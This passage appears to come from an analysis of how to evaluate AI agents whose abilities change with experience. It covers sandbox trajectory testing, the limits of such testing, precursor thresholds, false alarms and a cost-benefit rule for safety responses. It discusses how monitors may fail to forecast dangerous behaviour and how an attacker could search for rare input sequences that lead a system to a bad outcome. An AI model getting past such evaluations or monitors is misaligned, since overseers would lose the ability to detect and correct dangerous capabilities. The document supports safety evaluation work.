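Even a thorough report describes a system at one moment, but an inability argument has to hold for as long as the system is in use. An agent that keeps notes may be much more capable after six months in a laboratory than on its first day. Claude Opus 5.5's gains from practice at Epoch AI's card game are a small example of this.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study trajectories, the paths along which a system's abilities and habits change with experience. Ideally, evaluators would test a system after every change, but systems change too often, and differently for each user. The researchers propose a sandbox in which many copies of a system go through long series of sessions. Some copies would follow scripts, some would deal with simulated users, and some would choose their own tasks. At intervals, evaluators would switch off each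 copy's learning, test it, and let it continue. The results would show what the system can turn into, and evaluators could use them to train a monitor that forecasts how a system in real use will change.

If 100 copies each ran for 50 sessions, with a test after every fifth session, evaluators would have to run 1,000 tests instead of one. Each test would have to be far shorter than METR's month-long protocol.

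Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe two deeper obstacles. A system may be chaotic, like the weather, so tiny differences in its early experience lead to completely different behaviour later. It may also settle into one of several stable patterns, and the sandbox may never produce the experience that leads to a dangerous pattern. Evaluators can confirm that a danger exists from a single bad trajectory, but they can't rule it out by observing good ones, however many they collect.

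Tests in a large sandbox can still bound the risk from ordinary use. If 300 simulated histories all end well, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar real histories would end badly. But 1% of a million users is 10,000 people. The calculation also doesn't cover an attacker who looks for the rare sequence of inputs that leads to a bad outcome.

Some people object that existing output filters are sufficient. The researchers answer that filters can miss abilities a system develops later, or catch them too late. Others say that testers already try to find out what a model could become by fine-tuning it and trying to make it misbehave. The researchers agree that the aim is similar, but say such testing ignores what a particular system has experienced since release. A more pessimistic objection is that no general-purpose system that learns could avoid chaos and hidden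 patterns. The researchers accept that this is possible and want experiments to test it.

The objection about existing practice is a good one for today's agents, whose weights stay fixed. Most of what such an agent has learned is in its notes, which evaluators can copy. They could give a fresh copy of the agent the notes from six months of real laboratory work, test it with and without them, and repeat this every few months. That would be much cheaper than a sandbox and use real experience. But evaluators couldn't use it to predict what the agent will learn next, and it wouldn't work for systems that change their own weights.

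Developers could also make systems easier to evaluate. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, and pausing or reversing its learning when a monitor can no longer predict its behaviour. They admit these measures are voluntary. Limiting accumulated experience would also make an agent less useful for long projects, so a laboratory racing its competitors would have a strong reason to refuse.

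### Acting too late or too often

Agents could speed up research before they are dependable, by retrying work that a program can check and by assisting people. A developer that waits for dependable agents before treating automated research as a serious risk could therefore respond too late. In METR's 2025 data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio holds and horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach any given task length at 80% success seven to nine months after they reach it at 50%.

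The opposite mistake is to trigger full safeguards whenever a long-context score improves. In the first invented example, 100 of every 1,000 models would be over the threshold, and 95 of those would pass the test. But so would 540 of the other 900, so 85% of the alarms would be false. A developer that had to halt its work for each alarm would soon abandon the rule or look for an easier test.

The cost of the response should determine how much evidence it needs. If a response costs $C$ and would prevent harm $H$ in the case where the model really is over the threshold, it is worthwhile when the probability $p$ satisfies

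$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

If the probability of harm is 15%, any response whose downsides are less than 15% as large as the harm it would prevent is justified. A month of harder tests probably meets that standard, while an indefinite halt to development may not. Clymer and colleagues add that the acceptable probability should be lower for more extreme harms, as it is in aviation.

If only an agent's retrieval score rises, evaluators should just give it harder tests. If the agent also handles long, changing histories well and improves with practice, the developer should tighten security and ask outsiders to review the evidence. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. The developer should take on the full duties attached to a threshold when there is more direct evidence of the danger, such as research that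 experts accept or a measured rise in the laboratory's pace.

This approach works only if the warning comes early enough. Barnett and Thiergart note that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be so small that a model crosses it between two tests. At the current rate measured by METR, time horizons grow about threefold in six months, so evaluators who test twice a year could easily miss a twofold gap. Testing after every fixed gain in general ability, instead of by the calendar, would reduce that risk.

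A single advance might also produce both abilities at once, in which case precursor tests would give no warning, however often evaluators ran them. Developers should also measure the pace of their own research, even though doing so is slow.
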